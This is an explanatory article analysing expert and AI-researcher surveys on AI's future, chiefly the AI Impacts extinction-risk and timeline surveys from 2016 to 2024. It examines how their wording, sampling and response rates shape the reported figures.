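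Among respondents who took a side, the hopeful share was 63% in 2018, 33% in early 2023, 30% later that year, 41% in 2025 and 49% in 2026. The question changed each time, so the apparent fall and recovery may not reflect a change in opinion. The 2026 figure is also uncertain because the center published two sets of numbers. The full results have 31% predicting more satisfaction and 32% more dissatisfaction, while Anderson and Rainie's executive summary gives 33% and 31%, which makes the hopeful group the larger one.

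### Hopeful about transport, worried about war

For the 2040 study, Rainie and Anderson asked the experts about each of 25 areas of life. On warfare, 61% expected a more negative than positive effect and 14% expected the reverse, according to a comparison by the Imagining the Digital Future Center. On the quality of life in cities, 48% expected a more positive effect and 10% a more negative one. The study also included an Ipsos poll of 1,021 US adults about 15 of the areas. The table combines the "far more" and "somewhat more" answers on each side.

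| Area of life | Experts: more positive | Experts: more negative | US adults: more positive | US adults: more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving people and goods | 77% | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Day-to-day work tasks | 72% | 7% | 31% | 29% |
| Environmental protection | 52% | 20% | 22% | 23% |
| Employment opportunities | 27% | 43% | 10% | 55% |
| Basic human rights | 21% | 54% | 8% | 41% |
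| Reducing wealth inequalities | 12% | 70% | 8% | 37% |
| Politics and elections | 9% | 67% | 7% | 51% |
| Privacy | 8% | 79% | 5% | 66% |

Whether this group appeared hopeful or worried depended on the topic. Almost no one was pessimistic about AI's effect on transport or optimistic about its effect on privacy. Answers differed even on closely related questions, with 72% expecting AI to improve people's daily work but only 27% expecting it to improve their chances of having a job.

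Positive answers outnumbered negative ones in 14 of the 25 areas. Yet respondents who felt more concerned than excited outnumbered those who felt the reverse by more than two to one. This may be because respondents cared more about war and politics than about shopping and transport, while a count of areas gives each the same weight. The mood question was also about progress toward AGI, whereas the 25 questions were about AI.

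The 2025 round had nearly the reverse pattern. Respondents expected mostly negative effects on nine of 12 human traits, including empathy, mental well-being and the willingness to think deeply, and mostly positive effects only on curiosity, decision-making and creativity. But half of them said the overall change would be for better and worse "in fairly equal measure". A reader can't work out the overall answer in either study by counting the specific ones.

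The 2040 study also asked how likely it was that AGI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" at some point, probably after 2040. Of the experts, 48% called this very or somewhat likely and 46% called it very or somewhat unlikely. The word "could" makes the 48% hard to interpret, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% may both think it very likely that AGI could pose such a risk. The result therefore cannot be compared with the share of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys who gave at least a 10% chance to an extinction-level outcome.

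### Pew's 2025 survey of AI specialists

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found a much more hopeful group of experts. Pew drew its sample of experts from people who had written papers for AI conferences or presented at them. It surveyed only those based in the United States and interviewed 30 of them at length (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2025). For comparison, it also surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024.

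Ray's Curation (2025) reprints Pew's finding that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew also asked how people felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

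The experts in Elon's 2040 study, which came out 13 months earlier, leaned the other way, with 16% more excited than concerned and 37% more concerned than excited. Differences in the sampling, the question and the time span could all contribute to the gap. The middle option does not explain it, because both organisations let people say they were neither mainly excited nor mainly concerned.

Pew's sampling frame covers people who work on AI, while Elon's list also includes lawyers, sociologists, teachers and campaigners. AI researchers may be more hopeful because they know the technology better, because hopeful people choose to work on it, or because their careers depend on it. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Pew's frame at least defines a population, so readers know whose opinion the 56% is meant to estimate. The frame leaves out engineers who build AI systems but never publish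 or present.

The questions also differ in subject. Pew's phrase "the increased use of AI in daily life" may call to mind chatbots and route planners, whereas Elon's question was about machines with general abilities that might not exist yet. Only 45% of Elon's experts thought scientists were likely to agree by 2040 that AGI had arrived. Neither mood question required respondents to weigh benefits against risks, as some surveys of AI researchers do.

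Pew's question about positive effects covers the United States over 20 years, while the 2018 canvassing covered effects on most people over 12 years. An expert who thinks AI will make the United States richer at the expense of poorer countries could give a hopeful answer to Pew in 2025 and a worried one in 2018. The longer span also leaves more time for both benefits and the slow harms that McLaughlin described.

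The wide gap between experts and the public also depends on which experts a pollster asks. The conference authors Pew surveyed were much more hopeful than the public, but the experts on Elon's list were not. On wealth inequality, Elon's experts were far more negative than the public (70% to 37%), although 30% of the public chose "not sure", an answer that does not appear in the experts' published results. Elon University's *Poll: Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* put Elon's 2025 question about being human to US adults. It found that 9% expected change mostly for the better and 25% mostly for the worse, fairly close to the experts' 16% and 23%.

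Pew has trend data for the public because it has repeated its question about AI in daily life. Aigazine reports that the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, while the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 10%. The 2021 figures happen to match those for the experts canvassed in early 2023. Pew and Elon have not repeated a question like this with their canvassed experts, so nobody can tell whether those experts' views moved in the same direction.

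## The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2024: how the answers moved

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Between the last two waves, the median probability they gave to an extinction-level outcome doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. AI Impacts writes to a new set of authors each time, so these figures alone do not show whether the rise came from researchers changing their minds or from different researchers replying.

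### The four waves

Katja Grace has led all four waves. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she writes that the questions have stayed almost identical, apart from small updates to task descriptions and some additions, so that the answers are comparable over time. The invitation list has changed more. In 2016 and 2022 it consisted of authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR.

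| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | NeurIPS and ICML | NeurIPS and ICML | Six venues | The same six venues |
| Invitations | About 1,600 | About 4,300 | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents analysed | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Year by which HLMI has an even chance of existing | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median probability of an extinction-level outcome (general question) | Not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |

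AI Impacts ran the 2024 wave in December but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited people who had published at the six venues in 2023, then removed those it had invited by mistake, which cut the number of respondents from 2,052 to 1,580. The 10% response rate includes the respondents AI Impacts later removed. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That must be an error, since the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

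The expected date of HLMI moved earlier with each new wave, by two years between 2016 and 2022, twelve between 2022 and 2023, and five between 2023 and 2024. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave, but Grace and colleagues count thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 dates, which implies 2060.) Portfolio reports that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 over the whole series. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change in the forecast.

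The median probability given to the worst case stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, even though the forecast date moved most in that period. It doubled to 10% the following year, while the date moved less than half as far.

### How AI Impacts identifies net optimists

Each wave has included the five-outcome question that AI Impacts adopted from Müller and Bostrom. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probabilities in 2016, for outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, were 20, 25, 20, 10 and 5%.

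These medians add up to 80%, although every respondent's answers added up to 100%. Each median is the middle of a separate list, and a different person may be in the middle of each one. In an extreme case, if three people each put 100% on a different outcome, the median for all five outcomes is 0%. So nobody can work out the share of net optimists from the medians. An analyst has to go through the respondents one by one, add up each person's two good outcomes and two bad outcomes, and compare the totals. The neutral outcome does not count for either side. Four invented respondents show what the method picks up:

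| Respondent | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Good against bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 10% | 70 to 15 | Net optimist |
| Ben | 0% | 6% | 90% | 4% | 0% | 6 to 4 | Net optimist |
| Chen | 45% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 45% | 45 to 45 | Neither |
| Dina | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40 to 50 | Net pessimist |

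Ben expects HLMI to make little difference, but he is in the same group as Ana, who thinks it will probably be wonderful and puts the chance of something like extinction at one in ten. Dina is a net pessimist, yet she thinks an extremely good future is much more likely than Ben does.

Many real respondents resemble Ana and Dina. In 2023, 68% of respondents were net optimists, and 48% of those optimists gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents therefore expected a good result on balance while taking the worst case seriously. Among net pessimists, 59% gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. The 32% who were not net optimists include people like Chen as well as net pessimists, so it would be wrong to report that a third of researchers were pessimists.

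AI Impacts summarised these results by writing that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. Whether that is fair to the optimists depends on what counts as confident. The other 52% of the net optimists, a sizeable group at about 35% of all respondents, gave the extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. Some of them may still have had milder doubts, because someone can give 2% to the extremely bad outcome and 30% to the on balance bad one.

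The 68% figure comes from 2023, and Portfolio's account of the 2024 wave does not give a new one. An article that combines "68% are optimists" with "the median risk is 10%" therefore mixes two samples. The rise in the median is little evidence of whether the optimistic majority has shrunk, because a researcher who raises the chance of the worst case from 5% to 10% and lowers the chance of good outcomes to match will nearly always still be a net optimist. Of the two questions, only the five-outcome one assumes that HLMI exists.

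### Why the median doubled and the mean did not

The general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause an extinction-level outcome. It doesn't specify a deadline or a particular cause. AI Impacts gives this question to about half of the respondents, chosen at random, and one of two variants to the others.

The answers vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares them with chatbots' answers to the same question. It reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered in 2023 gave answers from 0 to 100%, and that the range was still 0 to 70% without the lowest and highest 5% of answers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports that in December 2024 a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

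Most people answer such a question with a round number, which makes the median jump. People unsure whether the risk is nearer 5% or 10% will rarely write 7%. If many people answer 5% and many answer 10%, the median will normally be one or the other, and it can switch when only a few people change their answers. In the following example, 100 invented researchers answer the question in two successive years.

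| Answer | People in the first year | People in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 22 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 23 |
| 25% | 14 | 14 |
| 65% | 14 | 14 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **10%** |
| **Mean** | **16.0%** | **16.15%** |

In the first year, 52 people answer 5% or less, so the 50th and 51st people in the sorted list both answer 5%. Then three of the hundred people move from 5% to the next round number, 10%. That leaves 49 people at 5% or below, so the 50th and 51st now answer 10% and the median has doubled. The mean hardly changes, because the three moves add only 15 percentage points to a total of 1,600.

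The actual mean rose by 2.1 points, more than this mechanism can easily produce. Moves from 5% to 10% alone would raise the mean that far only if 42 in every 100 people made them. Three in 100 moving from 5% to 75% would have the same effect. The published averages are therefore consistent with either a small shift among many researchers or a large shift among a few.

The rise in the mean could also be partly due to chance. The 2023 answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of 23 points. If about 750 people answered the general question in 2024, and their answers were equally spread out, two random samples from an unchanged population would differ by 2.1 points or more about one time in twenty. The higher mean is therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that the whole group had become more worried. The medians add little to this evidence.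 At least half of the 2023 respondents answered 5% or less, and at least half of the 2024 respondents answered 10% or more. The share answering 10% or more must have risen, but it could have gone from 49% to 51% or from 40% to 58%.

Hanania draws a bleaker lesson from the quartiles. He argues that non-experts can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that here the data show that the field "can't agree on anything". His reaction is reasonable, since the middle half of the answers alone runs from 1 to 25%, a spread that neither the median nor the mean conveys. But it's too sweeping, because the same researchers were much closer to agreement about harms that have already begun. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public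 opinion. The share was 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals, which nobody has yet seen.

### The share who answered 10% or more

News reports often quote the share of researchers who gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance, but it is easy to compare the wrong figures across years. Portfolio gives 51% for 2024, while Grace and colleagues give a range of 38 to 51% for 2023. The apparent change is therefore anywhere from zero to a rise of 13 points, depending on which 2023 figure is used.

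The 2023 range and the 51% from 2024 cover different sets of questions. The range spans the results of four questions, including the five-outcome question, and each end comes from a single question. The 51% pools the 1,489 answers to the general question and its two variants. A comparable figure for 2023 would have to pool the answers to the same three questions.

According to AI Impacts' FAQ, one of the three questions had a median of 10% in 2023 and the other two had medians of 5%. At most half of the respondents to a question with a median of 5% can have answered 10% or above, so the 51% must come from the question with the higher median. Pooling all three questions would give a share below 51%. The pooled share therefore rose between 2023 and 2024, as did the share on the general question alone, but these figures are not enough to calculate by how much.

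The mean is easier to compare because Portfolio gives both versions for 2024. It was 18.3% on the general question and 18.2% when all three questions are pooled, so for that year it made almost no difference which figure a journalist quoted.

### Faster, slower or the same

The 2023 and 2024 waves also asked which global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 38% chose a faster rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 35% a slower one. In 2024, the shares were 34%, 29% and 34%. These add up to only 97%, and rescaling them to 100% puts the share who preferred a slower rate at about 35%, the same as in 2023.

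Although the median doubled, the supporters of slower progress did not become more numerous, but more of them wanted a drastic change. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9%, so the share choosing "somewhat slower" must have fallen, from about 30 to about 25%. Support for faster progress fell by about four points. About as many researchers wanted to go slower as wanted to go faster, so they did not give the industry a mandate to speed up. The question concerns the pace of the whole world, so the answers do not show how many would want one company or country to slow down alone.

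Opinion on safety research is less evenly divided, and support for it rose much earlier. The share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more or much more priority was about half in 2016, about 70% in 2022 and 2023, and 72% in 2024. One reader of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, welcomed the increase and hoped that pressure from academics would win over the public too. The median for the extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, so researchers apparently came to think that the risk deserved more work but not that it was larger, unless the 2016 and 2022 surveys simply reached different groups of researchers.

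### Changed minds or changed samples

That possibility affects every comparison between the waves. Suppose 50% of researchers at one group of conferences are concerned about AI, and 40% at a second group. A pollster surveys only the first group one year and both groups the next, when 40% of her respondents come from the first group and 60% from the second. Measured concern falls six points, from 50% to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 44%, although nobody has changed their mind.

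A composition effect can also hide a real change. If concern rises by six points in both groups, to 56% and 46%, the mixed sample gives 0.4 × 56 + 0.6 × 46 = 50%, and the pollster reports that opinion is stable even though both groups became more worried. In either case, she can show what happened by publishing each group's results separately.

AI Impacts similarly expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023. The median on the general question was 5% both before and after. The 2023 respondents from the two original venues, NeurIPS and ICML, gave answers much like those of the whole sample, so it is unlikely that calmer newcomers from the other venues offset growing worry among NeurIPS and ICML authors. The same comparison suggests that authors at these two conferences did come to expect HLMI sooner, and that the wider invitation list did not cause the twelve-year jump.

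The list of venues cannot explain the doubling of the median in 2024 either, because AI Impacts used the same six as in 2023. But the people who publish at those venues change every year, as new authors arrive, many of them students, and others leave the field or stop publishing. In the table of 100 invented researchers, the median would be the same if the three people who moved from 5% to 10% had instead left and been replaced by three others who answered 10%.

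Known differences of opinion within the sample could also produce such an effect. According to AI Impacts' FAQ, respondents in 2023 with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than the rest. If their share of the sample grew in 2024, the overall median would have risen without anyone becoming more worried. Women, who made up only about a tenth of the researchers, tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues for several years. The surveys may be losing the people who know the newest systems best, and it isn't obvious whether their absence makes the results look more hopeful or more worried.

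Ruling out a composition effect requires asking the same people again. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group of AI researchers and also recontacted people who had answered the 2016 survey. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before for a forecast of AI progress. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they report that the newly contacted researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 survey. The respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, including machines that can assemble any LEGO set or compose a Top 40 hit. They were also optimistic about AI's effect on humanity, giving an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%.

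With that 2% placed between AI Impacts' results, the median goes from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019 and back to 5% in 2022. Researchers may have become calmer for a few years and then more worried again. But Zhang and colleagues also asked about human-level machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, which is a less demanding definition than AI Impacts' HLMI. A less capable machine is less likely to cause extinction, so someone whose views hadn't changed could answer 2% for one and 5% for the other. And since 2% and 5% are both popular round answers, a small group could again have moved the median from one to the other.

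The 2% also doesn't show whether the people from 2016 had changed their minds. That would require comparing each person's 2016 and 2019 answers to a question with the same wording. Between 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts had a good opportunity to make such a comparison. Many researchers publish every year, so many people must have received both invitations, and some probably replied twice. A rise in their answers would be strong evidence that opinion had moved, but if their answers stayed the same while the total went up, the newcomers would have caused the increase.

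Until someone makes that comparison, the best-supported conclusion about the worst case is that a somewhat larger share of the researchers who replied gave it at least a 10% chance at the end of 2024 than a year earlier. Nobody knows how much of the increase came from people changing their minds. The evidence for a real change is stronger for the predicted date of HLMI, which moved by many years and also moved among authors at the original venues.

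### Answers from before 2025

Researchers answered the newest survey in December 2024, before the AI developments of 2025 and 2026, and their answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Portfolio presented the results as background to a series of public warnings by current and former employees of AI companies, and argued that the age of the data does not make them less important. That is right for Portfolio's purpose, which was to show that the latest headlines did not create researchers' worry, because answers from before those headlines are better evidence of this than new ones would be. But the 10% median and the even split over pace describe researchers' views in December 2024, and it is a guess to report them as current views in late 2026.

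The earlier waves give little help with that guess. Between the summer 2022 wave and October 2023, OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4, and few periods in the field's history have brought so much news. The expected date of HLMI moved by twelve years over that period, but the median probability of an extinction-level outcome stayed at 5%.

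## The AI Impacts surveys: question wording and who replied

The results of the AI Impacts surveys depend on the wording of each question and on which researchers answer. In 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad or extinction-level outcome ranged from 9% to 19.4% across four similar questions. In 2024, researchers who forecast when machines could do every "occupation" gave a date 56 years later than those who forecast when machines could do every "task". Nine in ten of the people invited that year did not reply.

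### Four questions about the worst case

AI Impacts puts most of its questions to a random 5 to 50% of respondents. This keeps the questionnaire to about 16 minutes and lets AI Impacts compare different wordings of the same question. Because the versions are assigned at random, each group should have a similar mix of hopeful and worried people, so a large difference between their answers can be attributed to the wording.

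In the general version in 2023, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and ...". The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. Each respondent received one of these three versions and the five-outcome question. The medians and means in the table are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares are from Grace and colleagues.

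| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Katja Grace points out in her October 2025 methodology FAQ for AI Impacts that 95% of the 2,778 respondents answered one of the three versions. Only 655 answered the 100-year version, so anyone who looks up that version alone may conclude that most people avoided the subject. Weighted by group size, the three shares average 46.5%, which is the right figure to compare with the pooled 51% from 2024.

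Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be a more likely cause than AI advances of every kind. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high as the median for all AI advances, and the mean was 3.2 points higher. If both groups' answers were equally spread out, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 300 tries. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, with different respondents.

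One possible explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to picture, while the general version leaves people to think of causes themselves. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a specific story as likelier than the broader claim that contains it, but no respondent did so here because nobody saw both versions. The version that names a cause is also ambiguous, and some people may have read it as asking how likely extinction is if humans cannot control advanced AI. A higher answer to that question is reasonable.

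The 100-year version has a lower mean and a lower share than the general one, as logic requires. Taken at face value, the two means imply that about nine tenths of the risk falls within the next century, but the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance.

Answers to the five-outcome question are the hardest to reconcile with the rest. "Extremely bad" should cover at least as much as extinction and disempowerment, but its mean of 9% is little more than half the general version's 16.2%. Grace and colleagues call the answers close, which is true only of the medians. The gap is more puzzling because only the five-outcome question asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. If HLMI is 80% likely, a 9% risk in those futures contributes 7.2 points to the overall probability. To reach 16.2%, the other 9 points must come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, where the risk would have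 to be 45%.

A commenter on a forum post by AI Impacts described how this could happen, saying the survey's dates were of little use because AI "could totally kill literally everyone" before anyone had built HLMI. This view is coherent, but probably too few respondents held it to explain the gap. The answer format is a simpler explanation. People who have to divide 100% among five boxes tend to put something in each, which leaves less for the last one. Someone answering a single question can instead write 50% to mean "no idea". Some respondents may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad".

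Grace argues that the three versions support one another. Anyone who gives extinction a 5% chance within 100 years must give it at least 5% over all time, so the median for the general risk should be at least 5%. That inference requires people to answer consistently, and the loss-of-control result suggests that as a group they don't. But her conclusion doesn't depend on it, because each of the four questions had a median of at least 5%.

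She is more cautious about what the 5% refers to. She concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the surveys do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and she suspects that the extinction part is small. If so, people who cite "a 5% risk of extinction" are misreporting the answer to a broader question.

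Another doubt is whether people who write 5% mean something far smaller. In the earlier research where estimates differed by a factor of almost a million, the low answers came from people who had first read, for example, that lightning has a 1-in-300,000 chance of killing someone, and who then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a respondent who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many people answered 10% or more, which is hard to read as an attempt at a tiny number. Both points are persuasive, but all the AI Impacts versions ask for a percentage, so they can't show what researchers would say in the "1 in X" format.

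### Two dates for almost the same event

The largest effect of wording in the series is on forecast dates. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which is defined by tasks. Others forecast the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption by employers. Portfolio reports that in 2024 the forecast year for a 50% chance was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor.

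An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be at most slightly later than the date for HLMI. The 56-year gap was the smallest so far, after 69 years in 2023 and 104 in 2022.

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before people forecast the automation of all labour, they have to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that they expect to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought of a stubborn case will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". (In 2023 the most common kind of job they named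 was in computing and mathematics, which is their own line of work.)

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90% chance of arriving, and half gave the probability that it would arrive within a set number of years. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts combines the two groups' answers into a single forecast.

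Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that combining such answers requires judgement calls, first in fitting a curve to each person's three numbers and then in merging the curves. These choices matter most for distant dates. The 2023 forecast for all occupations was 2116, 93 years away, but half of the respondents had given probabilities for only 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If one of them answered 5, 10 and 25%, the year in which that person's forecast reaches 50% depends on the curve the analyst chose. In December 2024 Ben Weinstein-Raun, who co-authored the survey, published a reanalysis of the 2023 data on the AI Impacts blog, with new charts and open-source code that lets outsiders try other choices. The extinction medians do not have this problem because they involve no curve fitting.

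The outcome answers also look steadier than the dates. In 2024 the two automation forecasts were 18 and 74 years away, a fourfold difference, while the highest mean among the three extinction versions of 2023 was only about a third higher than the lowest. But those three versions share most of their words, so comparing them is a weak test of how much wording matters. AI researchers also know far more about automating work than about how civilisations end. If swapping "tasks" for "occupations" moves their forecasts by decades, a larger change to the extinction question could well move those answers too. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers do not consider the risk negligible, but they don't show whether the typical estimate is 3%, 5% or 10%.

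### What the other 90% might think

Random assignment makes the groups within the survey comparable, but it does nothing about the people who never take part. In 2024, 2,052 of 19,874 invitations brought a reply, or 10.3%. Of those who answered an extinction question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. If x is the percentage of the non-respondents who would have done the same, the percentage among everyone invited is

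0.103 × 51 + 0.897 × x

| Share of non-respondents who would give at least 10% | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Half the respondents' share (25.5%) | 28% |
| The same share (51%) | 51% |
| One and a half times the share (76.5%) | 74% |
| All | 95% |

The calculation treats all 2,052 people as having answered an extinction question, although the 51% comes from only 1,489 answers. Using the smaller number would widen the range by a point or two at each end. The calculation also pools three wordings that produced different results, and it may count dead email addresses as refusals (in 2023, 8% of addresses failed). "Everyone invited" means authors at six publication venues, not all AI researchers.

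The answers alone cannot narrow the range, even though nobody seriously believes either extreme. Any figure for the whole group therefore depends on an assumption about the people who did not reply.

Some claims fail under mild assumptions about the people who did not reply. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and the response rate was 15%. If the share among the 85% who did not reply was ten points lower, at 48%, then fewer than half of those invited held this view, and the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk would not hold.

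Grace defends the response rate as normal for such a survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. She also cites a comparable recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a 4% response rate. These figures show that AI Impacts did its job competently, but the missing answers are still a problem, as they are in other surveys with low response rates.

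### The checks on who took part

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they replied. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But it also named some of the organisers, gave their affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients who knew the series could guess what else it covered. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. She noticed no systematic effect on the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

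Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could look through three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. People like Thomas Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, may be among them. But even if all 492 would have answered below 10%, including them would lower the share answering 10% or more on the general version only from 47% to about 40%. About 15,000 others had working addresses but never opened the survey. The main reason to think its subject did not keep them away is that the invitation was vague.

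AI Impacts offered payment to attract people with no particular interest in that subject. It first offered $50 to about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another 1,000. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Grace suggests that a future survey could pay some people much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. That would be a better test than any so far, because it would bring in some of the people who don't reply now.

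Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Some groups were clearly less likely to respond.

| Group | Participation in 2023 | Opinions of those who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median extinction-level risk as academics (5%) |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
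| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, compared with 58% of everyone |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average | Median risk of 10% among those with Asian first degrees, compared with 5% for Europe and North America |

Margaret Mitchell was therefore right to suspect that busy senior people drop out more often, but in 2023 the highly cited researchers who replied were about as worried as everyone else. Long experience made more difference than citations, since only 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance or more. The shortage of replies from Asia probably makes the overall result understate concern slightly.

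Such a comparison can correct only for publicly available traits. Two professors of the same age, in the same country and with similar publications may disagree completely about AI, and the one who thinks the subject absurd may be less likely to reply.

It also reveals little about the companies that build the most advanced systems. Few of their researchers are invited, and the 2023 figures suggest that industry researchers who are invited are less likely to reply. The 5% median for industry doesn't show what researchers at these companies think, because it covers respondents from all kinds of companies, and the few people from leading AI companies who still publish may differ from colleagues who don't.

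AI Impacts has better evidence about people who started the survey. On average, 96% of those who saw a question in 2023 answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace works through the worst case, in which the least worried 5% left early and another 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. Dropout could have shifted the 2022 median more, because only 73% of respondents finished that survey. If the least worried 27% left, the true median would be the answer at about the 32nd percentile, which could well be below 5%.

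The strongest check on who replied shows that an excess of worried campaigners can't explain the 5% median. In 2023, 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were committed to reducing the risk and answered at least 10%, about 41% of the others would still have given an answer that high on the general version of the question. Respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also had a median of 5%.

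It is less clear whether thinking about the subject makes people more worried. One table in the article by Grace and colleagues shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Another table shows a median of 5% for what appears to be the same group, and the two figures can't both be right. On the extinction questions, the medians were 9% for people who had thought a lot and 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that worry may also lead people to think about the subject.

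Sceptics who refuse on principle are harder to count. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested they might make up about 10% of non-respondents. If none of them would have given at least 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 2024 share giving at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 46%. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who had declined to explain why, and only 12 did. Two of them said that, among other reasons, they wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI down. Twelve answers from thousands of people are far too few to establish how common that motive is.

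### The objections and Grace's replies

Several researchers told Scientific American that the survey is biased towards alarm, and one of their concerns is its funding. The survey's funders include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and AI Impacts has also received grants from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its supporters consider AI a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI resent its focus on existential risk at the expense of other issues.

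Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the FAQ, she writes that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She also argues that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it for the donors.

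This is a good answer to the charge of rigging the results, and critics can check the calculations because the anonymised data are public. It doesn't fully answer a milder complaint, that donors who worry about extinction will tend to fund people who already want to ask about it. Extinction can then become the most quoted part of the survey without anyone distorting anything.

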